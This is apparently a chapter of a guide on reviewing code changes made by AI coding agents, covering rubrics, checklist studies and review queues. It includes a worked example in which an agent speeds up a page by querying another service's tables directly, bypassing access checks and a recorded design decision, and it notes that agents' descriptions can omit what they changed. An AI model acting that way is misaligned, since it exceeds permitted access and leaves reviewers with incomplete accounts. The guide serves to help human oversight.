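Three new tests replace the old ones, and all three use a fake service. In the first, the service specifies a two-second wait and then accepts the booking. In the second, it specifies 60 seconds, and the library throws the same exception as before without waiting. The third uses a small subclass that overrides `SendAsync` and counts the calls, to confirm that every attempt goes through the override.

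The public surface is now identical to that of version 4.2.0, so the questions about need, visibility, consistency, exposed types and growth no longer apply. The new test settles the question about subclasses. The API owner still has to consider existing callers, because with the fix, a booking that used to fail within about a second can now take up to 30 seconds to succeed or fail.

Accepting the new behaviour seems reasonable here because it fixes a bug and stays within the documented time limit. Kubernetes also makes exceptions to its compatibility rules for obvious bugs, though only in extreme cases. A release note would let shops that prefer a quick failure know they can lower `Timeout`. The waiting could instead be off by default, which Microsoft suggests considering for new features that affect existing users, but then every shop with failing bookings would have to find the setting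 first.

The fix is also incomplete, because bookings still fail under the default settings if the service asks for a 60-second wait. The agent adds a sentence to the documentation of `Timeout` explaining that a longer limit allows longer waits, so each shop can decide how long its customers should wait. The change goes out as version 4.2.1. If a shop later wants to control the retries itself, it can file an issue with sample code, and the API owner can consider a public method without delaying a bug fix.

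## Questions to ask about an architecture change

Someone reviewing an architecture change has to find the agent's decisions before judging them, without the list of everything that became public that an API owner can start from. An import checker reports some new connections between parts, but it won't report that an agent has picked a database or decided where a calculation belongs, and the agent often doesn't mention these decisions.

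### Decisions that nobody announced

Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six coding tools and identified five ways in which agents make architectural decisions that almost nobody reviews as such:

- The choice of model affects the code's structure, because each model has its own habits.
- An agent that splits a task among sub-agents, each working on its own files, also decides where one part of the system ends and the next begins.
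- Without explicit rules, an agent falls back on whatever was common in its training data.
- Templates and one-prompt project generators come with a framework, a database and a login system already chosen.
- The tool's way of connecting to outside services becomes the system's way.

In one demonstration, Claude Code built a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. A prompt for a bot that answers questions from a list produced 141 lines of code in two files. A prompt that also required answers in a fixed, validated format produced 472 lines in four files. A prompt that let the bot look up accounts and hand over to a person produced 827 lines in six files.

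The longer programs do more, so their growth is less surprising than it looks. The additions that the prompts, as the paper summarises them, didn't request are more interesting. The second version gained code for retries and fallback answers, and the third gained a small database. Konrad and colleagues ran each prompt only once, with one tool, and present the result as an illustration.

They suggest writing a short impact statement before any code exists. For the second chatbot, it would list what the fixed format adds, which is two new ways to fail and about 330 lines for a validator, a retry handler and a fallback. A team could require the same statement at the top of every pull request from an agent, and the reviewer could compare it with the diff.

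### How far a prompt can move the structure

*Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (Sagenschneider, 2026) measured the effect of instructions with far more runs. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 made the same 60 changes, in the same order, to a demo application for a veterinary clinic. Each change added or revised a rule for registering a pet owner, such as how to standardise phone numbers. Every change began in a fresh session, so the agent knew about earlier work only from the code.

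One version of the application used Spring, a popular Java framework, where a new rule can be just a few more lines in an existing method. The other used OfficeFloor, where a new rule is a new function in a pipeline. The agents worked under five conditions, with ten runs for each combination of version and condition, and made 6,000 changes in all. The table shows how often the code passed all the tests for every rule so far, over the last 12 changes.

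| What the agent got besides the request | Spring | OfficeFloor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.7% | 32.5% |
| A paragraph asking for well-structured code | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| An automatic quality check, with one chance to clean up | 30.8% | 16.7% |
| The formula that scores the code's structure | 3.3% | 27.5% |
| Comments from an AI reviewer on structure | 3.3% | 12.5% |

The total complexity of the finished programs varied by only 7% to 20%, depending on the measure, but its location varied a lot in the Spring version. There, 34% of all edits were to a single file with the bare request, compared with only 12% with the scoring formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the share was 11% with the bare request, and none of the written instructions or automatic checks changed it much. The AI reviewer raised it to 15%, so a team that adds an AI reviewer is also making a decision about its architecture.

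Asking for better structure didn't make the programs more reliable. Nearly every change implemented its own rule correctly (98% to 100%), but many broke an earlier rule, and the AI reviewer's comments on structure didn't prevent that. The percentages in the table are rough because most runs ended either near zero or well above it.

Spreading the code out also brought no measurable benefit. An agent that had never seen the project recovered slightly more of the rules from the Spring version than from OfficeFloor. Changes to the Spring version were 15 cents cheaper and 48 seconds faster on average.

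Sagenschneider created OfficeFloor and discloses this as a competing interest, though the results on cost and comprehension are unfavorable to OfficeFloor. The OfficeFloor agents also had a guide with instructions to write small, narrow functions, so that version's steadiness may come from the guide rather than the framework. The experiment covers one application and one model, the conditions ran on different dates, and 60 changes may be too few to reveal the drawbacks of a crowded file.

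"Is this well structured?" looks like a poor review question, and reviewers will do better with questions that have factual answers. Agents arranged the code differently in response to different requests for good structure, and the experiment can't show that any arrangement was better. When given the scoring formula, they even moved logic into classes that Spring calls automatically, where a reader who follows the calls won't find it. The average number of such classes rose from 3 to 11.

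### The rubric

The ten questions below come from failures that researchers have documented and from older practice in evaluating architecture. Nobody has tested them as a set. The grading works the same way as in the API rubric.

| Question | Failure it targets | Evidence the author must supply | Answer that blocks the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dependencies:** which parts now rely on which? | A part can no longer run or change on its own | Every new link, including database queries, web requests and shared files | A link runs against the intended direction |
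| **Duplication:** does the project already do this? | A later fix reaches one copy and misses the other | The closest existing functions, and why the new code doesn't call them | An existing function would do, and there's no reason to avoid it |
| **Data ownership:** who owns the data it reads or writes? | The owner can't change its own tables | Each table, file or queue, with its owner | The code goes around the owner |
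| **New parts:** does it add a service, library or data store? | The team maintains something it never chose | What the existing parts can't do, and who will maintain the new one | An existing part would do, or nobody will maintain the new one |
| **Failure:** what happens when something it relies on is slow or down? | One fault spreads through the system | A test with the other part slow, and one with it switched off | A minor part can now stop an essential task |
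| **Security boundaries:** who can reach something they couldn't before? | One customer sees another's data | A test that attempts the forbidden access and gets an error | The code skips the usual access check |
| **Recorded decisions:** which design records apply? | The team reverses a decision without noticing | The records, and how the change fits them | It contradicts a record that is still in force |
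| **Next change:** how many parts would one likely request affect? | Small requests need work from several teams | One specific request, with the count before and after | The count rises, and a design that avoids this would work as well |
| **Reversal:** how would the team undo this in six months? | A trial becomes permanent | The steps, including what happens to stored data | Undoing it would lose data, and nobody has accepted that |
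| **Copying:** should the next agent do the same? | An exception becomes the normal way | A yes, or a comment in the code that marks the exception | Nobody wants a second copy, but the code looks like a model to follow |

### Reuse, access and copying

Several of these questions are based on recent measurements. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, each with two kinds of agent software, on 75 tasks in real Python libraries. Each task had five stages that built on the agent's earlier work. In the first stage, agents read 83.6% of the existing library functions that a good solution would use, but by the fifth they read only 35.4%.

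Agents also sometimes failed to reuse code they had found. They read almost all of the relevant functions they had written themselves, and the instructions listed those functions and encouraged reuse, but the share they called fell from 83.9% to 69.1%. By the end, 50.8% of the tasks contained at least one rewritten function, up from 13.8% after the first stage, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

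The measure of rewriting is indirect and can flag a legitimate variation, because it counts an existing function as rewritten if the new code doesn't call it but does call at least 80% of the functions that function uses. Still, the results suggest that reviewers need to ask an agent not only whether it looked for existing code, but also which function was the closest match and why it didn't call it. One good reason is that the team expects the two versions to develop differently, in which case, as Sagenschneider points out, two copies can be better than one shared function.

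There is less evidence on security boundaries. *Context Before Code* (Shuvo, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes building two systems with AI-generated code. One stores documents and chats for many separate projects, and its early generated code did not filter database queries by project. Such code works correctly while the database holds only one project, but it may show one project's data to another once a second is added.

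The developers then created several organisations and tried to reach one project's data from another, through both the interface and the API. This test is a good template for the evidence in the rubric. The report is one small team's review of its own work and gives no counts, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is.

The question about copying has stronger evidence, although that evidence concerns security flaws rather than forbidden imports. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of code from a real C or C++ project and asked an agent to write it again. They tested the agent on two versions of the project, which differed in whether similar code elsewhere included a safety check, such as one that stops a program from reading past the end of a block of memory.

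On identical tasks, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the surrounding code was insecure. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, but every agent tested showed the effect, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When agents instead wrote a new web application next to unrelated insecure ones, the share was only 3.4 points lower than when there were no other applications nearby.

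Warnings in the prompt reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review their own insecure code, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. Secure neighbouring code also made new code more secure. So when a reviewer insists on a clean version instead of approving a shortcut, they also improve the code that later agents will imitate.

### Turning "modifiable" into a question with an answer

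The question about the next change comes from the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed to evaluate whole systems. In *ATAM* (2000), Kazman, Klein and Clements observe that a requirement such as "the architecture shall be modifiable" has no operational meaning, because nobody could prove that a system fails it.

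ATAM replaces such words with scenarios. A scenario names an event, the circumstances, and a measurable response. One example in the report is adding a new message type to a system in less than a week of one person's work. An architect can trace that request through the design, count the parts that would have to change, and decide whether the system passes.

The method uses three kinds of scenario. Use cases describe how people use the system now, growth scenarios describe changes the team expects, and exploratory scenarios describe extreme situations, such as the system losing half its servers. Participants rank scenarios by importance and by how hard they seem to achieve, so that they can focus on those that are both important and risky. In one case, participants began with security and modifiability as their main concerns, and found through this exercise that speed and availability mattered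 too.

A full architecture evaluation takes far too much work for a pull request. For a large system, Bass, Clements and Kazman advise enlisting 12 to 15 stakeholders in addition to the evaluation team. A reviewer can instead use a single growth scenario and ask how many parts of the system it would affect with and without the change.

The agent shouldn't choose the scenario, because the choice largely determines the answer and the agent could easily pick a future request that its design happens to handle well. The team's history is a better source. If the team has altered a table four times in the past year, a fifth alteration is a fair test.

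Kazman and colleagues also list questions for checking modifiability directly, including whether any code bypasses the system's layers and how many places depend directly on how a data store arranges its data. Both questions are useful for reviewing agents' changes, because bypassing a layer is often the quickest way to make a test pass.

### Agreeing on a design before the code exists

Some of the rubric's questions are much easier to answer if the team has already written down what it wants. A design record does this for one decision and lists the alternatives the team rejected. The usual format, which Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), has a title, context, decision, status and consequences.

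Nygard argued that a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision without its reasons can only accept it blindly or change it blindly. Accepting it blindly leaves outdated decisions in place, and changing it blindly may destroy something the newcomer didn't know about. A coding agent is in this position at the start of every session.

Instructions written for agents usually leave out the reason for a rule. Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub repositories in which 74% of the directives for agents gave none. An agent can obey "never query another service's tables" without knowing the reason, but neither it nor a new reviewer can tell whether the rule still makes sense for the task.

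A record can be as short as five lines. This one belongs to an invented courier company:

```
12. Services get each other's data only through APIs (accepted March 2026)
Context: Several services need delivery data, and its tables change often.
Decision: Only the deliveries service will query the delivery tables.
Rejected: Shared tables, because every change would need all teams to agree.
Consequences: Some pages need a new endpoint. Revisit if APIs are too slow.
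```

*Architecture Decision Record* (2026), on Martin Fowler's website, recommends recording how confident the team is in a decision and what would make the team reconsider it. It also advises never editing an accepted record. If the team changes its mind, it writes a new record that replaces the old one, so the history of decisions stays intact.

Without a record of the design decision, the reviewer of a finished change has to judge both the design and whether the code implements it. Rejecting the design at that point means discarding working code. If the right people accepted a record beforehand, the reviewer only has to check that the code follows the decision, look for structural decisions the record doesn't cover, and consider whether anything has happened since that should reopen the decision. An AI reviewer can help with the first of these tasks.

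Agreement beforehand also gives the agent something to follow. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) compared formats for architecture specifications, and its baseline runs without guidance supported the premise that providing a specification helps. However, Ghimire and Damian cite a controlled study in which agents' test pass rates fell by an average of 27 points as tasks imposed more structural constraints. This possible drawback is a reason to record only decisions where a mistake would be serious.

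A record is much less useful if the agent writes it after the code. Konrad and colleagues propose extracting records automatically from an agent's reasoning. This would at least make the agent's decisions visible, but nobody would have weighed the alternatives before the work began. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes a focus group in which architects reported using AI to generate records but insisted on human judgement for the reasons behind a decision. That division of labour seems sensible, provided that a person accepts the record before the agent starts coding.

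### A faster report page

The courier company runs its business as several services. `deliveries` stores every parcel, and `reports` shows each shop a monthly summary of its parcels and costs. The summary page fetches parcels through the `deliveries` API one at a time. At 20 milliseconds each, a shop with 2,000 parcels waits 40 seconds. A maintainer asks an agent to speed it up, and the agent makes this change:

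```
-    parcels = [deliveries.get_parcel(id) for id in parcel_ids]
+    parcels = shared_db.query(
+        "SELECT status, price_cents FROM deliveries.parcels"
+        " WHERE shop_id = ? AND month = ?", shop_id, month)
```

The page now opens in under a second. All the tests pass because the test database holds both services' tables and a few ordinary parcels. The import checker finds no violations because `reports` already imported `shared_db` to read its own tables, and the other service's table name appears only inside a string. The checker's system map now shows one fewer dependency because the page no longer imports the `deliveries` client.

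The reviewer works through the rubric:

| Question | Answer for the agent's change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | `reports` now relies on the layout of a table inside `deliveries`. | Blocks |
| Duplication | The API leaves out cancelled parcels. The query replaces that code but omits the rule, so shops see inflated costs. | Blocks |
| Data ownership | `deliveries` owns the table, and the query goes around its API. | Blocks |
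| New parts | None. | Good |
| Failure | Most shops open the page at the end of the month. The author hasn't tested whether the queries would slow down new bookings. | On hold |
| Security boundaries | The API checks that a shop may see each parcel. The query skips that check and uses a login that can read every table, including recipients' addresses. | Blocks |
| Recorded decisions | Record 12 forbids this, and nobody has replaced it. | Blocks |
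| Next change | The deliveries team plans to split the price into price and tax. That would have affected one service and now affects two. | Blocks |
| Reversal | The team can restore the old lines in minutes, with no stored data to convert. | Good |
| Copying | Every slow page that shows another service's data could use the same trick, and nothing marks this one as an exception. | Blocks |

The answer about reversal is the most misleading on its own, because it suggests approving the change and fixing it later. The answer about copying shows why the fix will get harder. The data question is the most dependable way to find the problem, because the author has to list every table with its owner, and `deliveries.parcels` stands out on a list for `reports`.

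The page was slow because it made 2,000 requests, so the fix is to make one. The deliveries team adds an endpoint that returns all of a shop's parcels for a month except the cancelled ones, and `reports` calls it. Record 12 already covers this case, and the API is fast enough, so there's no reason to reopen the decision.

Suppose an endpoint takes a day to build and a caller takes half a day to change. Fixing the page now takes a day and a half. If ten such queries spread across six services and need four different endpoints, fixing them all will take nine days, plus the time to find queries that exist only as text. Some of that work isn't wasted, because the company would have needed most of the endpoints anyway. Coding agents could also rewrite the ten callers quickly.

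The wait is harder to shorten. AWS's *Shared-database-per-service pattern* explains that developers can drop a column from a shared database only if neither the current nor the previous version of any service refers to it. Each of the six services must therefore go through two releases after its fix is ready. If the slowest one releases monthly, the deliveries team could wait two months to remove the old price column. Without outside queries, the team could have removed it on its own schedule.

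A company could reasonably choose shared tables instead. *Pattern: Shared database*, on the microservices reference site microservices.io, lists simpler operation and familiar transactions among the benefits. It also lists the risk that one service's long transaction blocks another. But the company should record that choice in a new decision record, with the deliveries team's agreement, rather than make it as a side effect of speeding up a page.

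If record 12 stands, the company can enforce it without relying on reviewers. The same site's *Database per service* suggests giving each service a database login that can access only that service's tables, because developers will otherwise be tempted to bypass the API. With the same restriction in the test database, the agent's query would have failed the first time it ran.

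## Designing the checklist and carrying out the review

Answering the 19 questions in the API and architecture rubrics takes time that a reviewer could spend reading code. That's only worthwhile if written questions help reviewers find problems they would otherwise miss. The experiments provide good evidence for telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for, but much weaker evidence for adding a list of questions.

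### Whether checklists help reviewers find more

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 people, most of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which register new website users and contain two security flaws. If the database reports an error, the code writes the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protects stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

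The researchers gave one group no special instructions and told everyone else to look for security flaws. Some of those told to look for flaws also received a checklist. The generic checklist had 22 items, some of which didn't apply to the change, while the tailored one had only seven items, all relevant.

| Group | People | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 33 | 3% | 21% |
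| Told to look for security flaws | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Told, with the generic checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Told, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

People found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with the instruction alone, which is about 4.5 times the rate. The paper describes people who received it as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

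Neither checklist did significantly better than the instruction alone, though a useful effect is still possible. For MD5, the tailored checklist did 7 percentage points better than the instruction alone. With 41 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13 points worse to 28 points better.

Participants' comments suggest why the lists added so little. Most checklist users who missed the problem with MD5 and gave a reason said they lacked the knowledge, and one had considered the algorithm and judged it a good choice. An item can direct reviewers to a line of code, but they still have to know what's wrong with it. The lists did help some participants, who passed over the logged password at first but went back to look after reading the item about it.

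An older experiment is less favourable to checklists than its conclusion suggests. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009), 20 final-year students looked for 18 errors planted in a 156-line Java program, and half of the students had a checklist. The researchers combined the students into notional teams and reported no significant difference. But the individual scores average 46% without a checklist and 33% with one, a gap that would be significant in an ordinary t-test. The checklist users also finished sooner, after an average of 42 minutes compared with 59. They may have stopped when they reached the end of the checklist, but that is only a guess, given the 20 students and the toy program.

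In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) had 67 developers at an Indian outsourcing company review three changes to jEdit, a text editor. The changes contained 22 defects in all. Some developers worked without guidance, some had an 18-item checklist, and some had a guided version that took them through the same items class by class and method by method. Unguided reviewers found 7.0% of the defects, checklist users 9.7%, and users of the guided version 7.3%. The overall differences weren't statistically significant.

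There were some hints of a benefit. On the most complex change, checklist users found defects faster than unguided reviewers and reported less mental load. The guided version seemed to help on the smallest change, but not after the researchers adjusted for factors such as stress and review time. Its users also took about half an hour longer overall.

The participants did so badly that the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference. Most of them rarely reviewed code, and on the two large changes they answered fewer than half of the questions about what the code did. A checklist probably won't help reviewers much if they don't understand the change.

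Other results are also mixed. Braz and colleagues cite a student experiment in which checklist users found more problems and raised half as many false alarms, and two studies of requirements documents that found no significant difference.

None of these experiments involved code written by agents. The reviewers were mostly new to the code and were looking for bugs and security flaws, so the results don't show whether a checklist would help a maintainer notice an unneeded public function. Telling reviewers what to look for seems to be the lesson most likely to carry over, and it is also the easiest to apply. When a script sends a change to the API owner, the request should include a specific prompt, such as "This adds a public function. Check whether users need it."

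### What reviewers do with code labelled as AI-written

Some newer research covers changes written by agents, but it studies trust rather than checklists. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners how they review pull requests by people and by AI. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a person's. Their own reasoning through the critical cases was sufficient evidence for 55% when the author was an AI and for 29% when it was a person. Respondents also relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes.

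These answers describe what people believe they do. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small revisions labelled as human or AI work. Rahman and colleagues report that the label had no statistically supported effect, but that developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. They also cite a laboratory study of 28 students in which telling them that a language model wrote the code increased some kinds of checking.

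So a team can't rely on an "AI-written" label to make reviewers more careful. Keeping each change simple and focusing the checklist questions on the complicated parts will probably help more.

### Rules for writing the items

Akinola and Osofisan repeat the usual advice to keep a checklist to one page, or about 25 items. The two rubrics would fit within that limit, but few changes need both. A script can show the API questions only when the public API changes. The architecture questions need a broader trigger, since an import checker misses many structural decisions. The tailored checklist in the security experiment didn't measurably improve detection, so the best reason to keep the list short is to save reviewers' time.

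The script can also fill in details from the change. "Who outside the project needs this?" becomes "Who outside the project needs `get_discount`?", which is harder to answer in general terms. Asking once for each new public function or dependency is enough. The guided checklist for jEdit repeated its items for every class and method, and Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that this checklist gave developers too little freedom on larger changes.

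In both experiments, people could answer an item with a menu choice or a tick, which doesn't show what they looked at. An item that asks for a line number, a caller or the name of a test is harder to answer without opening the code. Neither study compared the two formats, so the argument for asking for evidence is only common sense, and reviewers who tick items without reading the code may also paste in evidence they haven't read. Answers with evidence take longer to write, which is another reason to keep the list short.

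An item should also contain the knowledge it depends on. For example, "Is the password algorithm on our approved list?" is a better item than "Is the password algorithm strong?", which doesn't help a reviewer who thinks MD5 is strong. Once an item is that precise, a program can often check it instead of a reviewer.

Checklists tend to grow because teams add questions after incidents and nobody feels responsible for deleting old ones. To find items that never catch anything, the team can log how often each one applies and how often it leads to a revision. If an item has applied to 60 changes without leading to a revision, its true hit rate is probably below 5%. That's a good reason to delete a question about naming, but a question about losing customers' data might be worth keeping even if its hit rate is only 1%.

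If agents read the checklist before they start work, an item that prevents a problem will rarely catch one in review, so the log can make a useful item look unnecessary. Before deleting such an item, the team can test it on changes made before the agents had access to it.

Akinola and Osofisan warn that checklists based on past defects can also lead reviewers to miss new kinds of defect. A quick precaution is to end the list with one open question: "Which parts of this change do the other questions not cover?"

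### Two poor items, rewritten

Akinola and Osofisan give "Is the inspected artifact correct?" as an example of a bad checklist question. It states a goal, but the reviewer has to work out everything else. Many review checklists contain questions that are nearly as vague.

| Poor item | Why it fails | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| Is the error handling appropriate? | It doesn't say which code to look at or what would be inappropriate | For each place where the change catches an error, which errors can arrive there, and what does the caller see after each one? |
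| Does the change follow our architecture? | A reviewer can say yes after a glance at the folder names | For each new import or query, where does the same part already reach the same place? Give the file and line, and check that it isn't a listed exception. If there's no such place, who agreed to the first one? |

A reviewer who answered the better error question would probably have caught the agents' mistake with Django's `lock()` function, because they would have had to list the errors that `OSError` covers.

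The clause about exceptions in the architecture question matters for `parcel` because the pricing code already imports `storage` in `old_rates.py`, which the team has listed for removal. Without that clause, a reviewer could use the existing violation to justify the new one.

### What the author must supply

The reviewer needs the author's answers before starting, because otherwise they have to work out what the author already knows. For the discount fix, the form at the top of the pull request could look like this:

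```
Task:            customers with a negotiated discount see the full price
Public surface:  adds get_discount(customer_id)
Dependencies:    pricing now imports storage
Evidence:        test_negotiated_discount fails without the fix
Not checked:     customers with two discounts
Responsible:     the maintainer who assigned the task
```

A script should fill in the lines about the public surface and dependencies, since the agent might leave something out. The agent can draft the evidence, but the last line has to name a person who has read the change and can answer questions about it. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 29% of practitioners said unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review of an AI-written change, about twice the figure for human-written changes. Rahman and colleagues also recommend that review tools distinguish what an agent claims from what a person has verified.

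Teams can also give the checklist to the agent. Braz and colleagues cite a study of the security checklist published by OWASP, a software security foundation. Outsiders were nearly three times as likely to find a new vulnerability when developers hadn't followed the checklist while writing the code. Companies that follow it may also take other precautions, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that giving agents the checklist would help only modestly, since agents often broke design constraints they had received in writing.

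Reviewers need to check an agent's description of its change against the code. The same model usually writes both, so a misunderstanding can appear in both, and the description may omit anything the agent treated as incidental. "Applies negotiated discounts and adds tests" would be a true description of the `parcel` change without mentioning the new public function or the new import. Rahman and colleagues cite research that links agents' descriptions to whether their changes get merged, so an incomplete description could plausibly affect that decision.

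The check has to go in both directions. Everything in the tools' reports should appear in the description, and every claim in the description should have something behind it. Some common claims are easy to test:

| Claim in the description | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "No changes to the public API" | Read the API comparison tool's report, then run the documentation's examples from the last release |
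| "Adds a test for the bug" | Remove the fix and confirm that the test fails |
| "Refactoring only" | Run the main branch's tests, unedited, on the new code |
| "Follows the existing pattern" | Ask for the file that contains the pattern, and open it |

A script can do most of the work for the first three. The refactoring check catches only the problems that the old tests detect, and it will fail if the change deliberately renames something those tests use.

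### The review, step by step

1. Read the issue and any relevant design record, and then the agent's description. Before looking at the code, write down what should change. For the discount fix, this might be "`quote` applies the discount, and users get nothing new to call."
2. Look at the reported differences in the public surface, dependencies and stored data. Here the reviewer sees a new function and a new import, and expected neither.
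3. Answer the questions that apply, using the author's evidence. Mark any answer that depends on code you haven't read.
4. Read the code those answers depend on, and then the rest of the change.
5. Merge the change, ask for rework or reject it. If an answer is still uncertain and a mistake would be hard to reverse, hold the change. Otherwise, the owner of that part of the system can accept the risk.
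6. Record the reason in the pull request.

The reviewer can send the discount fix back after the third step, before reading any of its arithmetic, because no outside user needs `get_discount` and the team's rules forbid the import. A reviewer who began with the pricing code might have spent time checking a calculation that the agent now has to rearrange.

The reviewer reads the issue before the agent's description because first impressions can distort a review. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) cites a field study that observed anchoring (giving too much weight to the first information received) and confirmation bias during code reviews. A reviewer who writes down the expected change first can compare it with the agent's account.

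The recorded reason can be short: "Sent back. `get_discount` has no outside user, and `pricing` may not import `storage`. Look up the discount in the caller." The agent can see from this what to do next, and a later reviewer can see why the function doesn't exist. These reasons also supply the log of which checklist items find problems. Zhou and colleagues' AI reviewer noticed design questions in the Linux kernel with the help of past decisions collected from written discussions of this kind.

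Reviewers need to repeat the second step each time a change comes back for another round, because a correction can introduce a new public function or dependency. Further rounds will be common. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

### Which files to read first

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and a file's position affects what people notice in it. Fregnan and colleagues asked 106 developers to review five short files, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. They swapped those two files for about half of the developers.

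One of the bugs denied a 10% discount to customers at a certain membership level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The difference was smaller for the other bug, a missing `break` statement that inflated some shipping costs. 52% found it when its file came first and 43% when it came last, which could be chance. The first file was on participants' screens for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three-quarters of participants thought the position hadn't affected them.

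The researchers also looked at 219,476 pull requests in popular Java projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the analysis accounted for the size of the edits and whether the file contained tests. Other differences between early and late files might still explain some of this gap, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

It's less clear that file order lets more bugs through in practice. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 merged pull requests and checked whether the next change to each file was a bug fix. The share of files for which it was rose only from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The measure is crude because it relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, and it counts more than half of all files as buggy. It also gives a bug rate of 35% for ten-file changes but over 60% for changes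 to two or three files, which is hard to believe as a measure of risk.

They also found, more usefully, that each additional file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. If each added file has the same effect, ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%, which is a good reason to ask an agent to split a large change.

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports a survey of 1,355 developers in which only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best order for reviewing files, and 64% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. Two-thirds wanted tools to group files by dependency or let reviewers choose the order.

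None of these studies tested the order proposed here, in which the reviewer starts with the code behind the interface and dependency differences. It is still a reasonable inference, because reviewers would see the decisions that are hardest to reverse when they are most attentive. In an alphabetical list, a long edit to `docs` would come before a change to `pricing`, and a change to `web` would come near the end, however much it mattered.

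Opening related files together also helps, because the reviewer has less to remember. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, reports an experiment with 50 participants. According to a summary by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues, a larger working memory helps reviewers find defects that only show up when they compare separate parts of a program. The courier company's faster report page had a defect like this. Its query looked fine until someone compared it with the API code it replaced, which left out cancelled parcels.

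After that, reviewers should be free to explore the code in any order. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) observed people whom others had recommended as great reviewers and found that they build their understanding opportunistically. The procedure fixes the starting point and the questions to answer, but a good reviewer will jump around in between.

### Using a published checklist

GitHub's guidance on reviewing AI-generated code applies to any programming language. Its items about deleted tests and nonexistent packages are specific, but its question about whether a change fits the project's architecture is too broad to answer as written. Each team has to break that question into narrower ones about its own system.

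Microsoft's post on agent-written .NET code is more useful for public APIs, although it covers only one platform. A sensible starting point is to combine GitHub's items on tests and packages with Microsoft's on visibility and naming, then rewrite them to require evidence.

Few checklists for agent-written changes have been tested, but a team can run a small trial of its own. It picks about 20 merged changes that it later regretted and 20 that it didn't, and gives them to reviewers who don't know which are which. For half of each group, the reviewers get only a one-line instruction about what to look for, without the checklist. The team can then keep the items that flag mostly regretted changes and drop those that flag both kinds equally often. It can also see whether the checklist adds anything to the one-line instruction. In Braz and colleagues' experiment, the checklists added nothing measurable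 to such an instruction.

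## When human review becomes the bottleneck

A careful review takes time, and coding agents have multiplied the changes that need one. If the time available for review doesn't also grow, changes wait in a queue. Studies of company records in 2026 mostly show longer waits but disagree on how much longer, and review isn't the only thing slowing teams down.

### What company records show

The most thorough evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could compare each adopter with firms that had not yet adopted. This method assumes that the two groups would have developed in similar ways without AI tools.

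Their November version covers 655 firms up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After a firm adopted coding agents, its developers submitted 35.7% more pull requests but finished only 13.7% more tasks, a borderline result. The time from submission to approval grew by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to start, reviews took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments on each change. An earlier version of the paper found that a larger share of changes needed revision.

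The 58.5% increase probably includes pauses while authors revise their code. If it were all working time, 35.7% more changes would have more than doubled reviewing hours, yet the economists estimate that review labour rose by only 43.4%. Coding labour fell by 22.7%, so firms were evidently moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

Bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the bad changes and that the slow queue shows review is working. That may be right, but a queue would delay finished work even if every change in it were perfect. Bug reports also wouldn't reveal most of the problems this kind of review is meant to catch, since people rarely report an unneeded public function as a bug.

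The figures are less certain than their decimal places imply. The August version of the paper used 718 firms and data up to March 2026. It put the rise in pull requests at 23% and ruled out a rise in finished tasks of more than 12%, which is less than the November estimate. Both versions found that review slows down and that much of the extra code doesn't turn into finished work.

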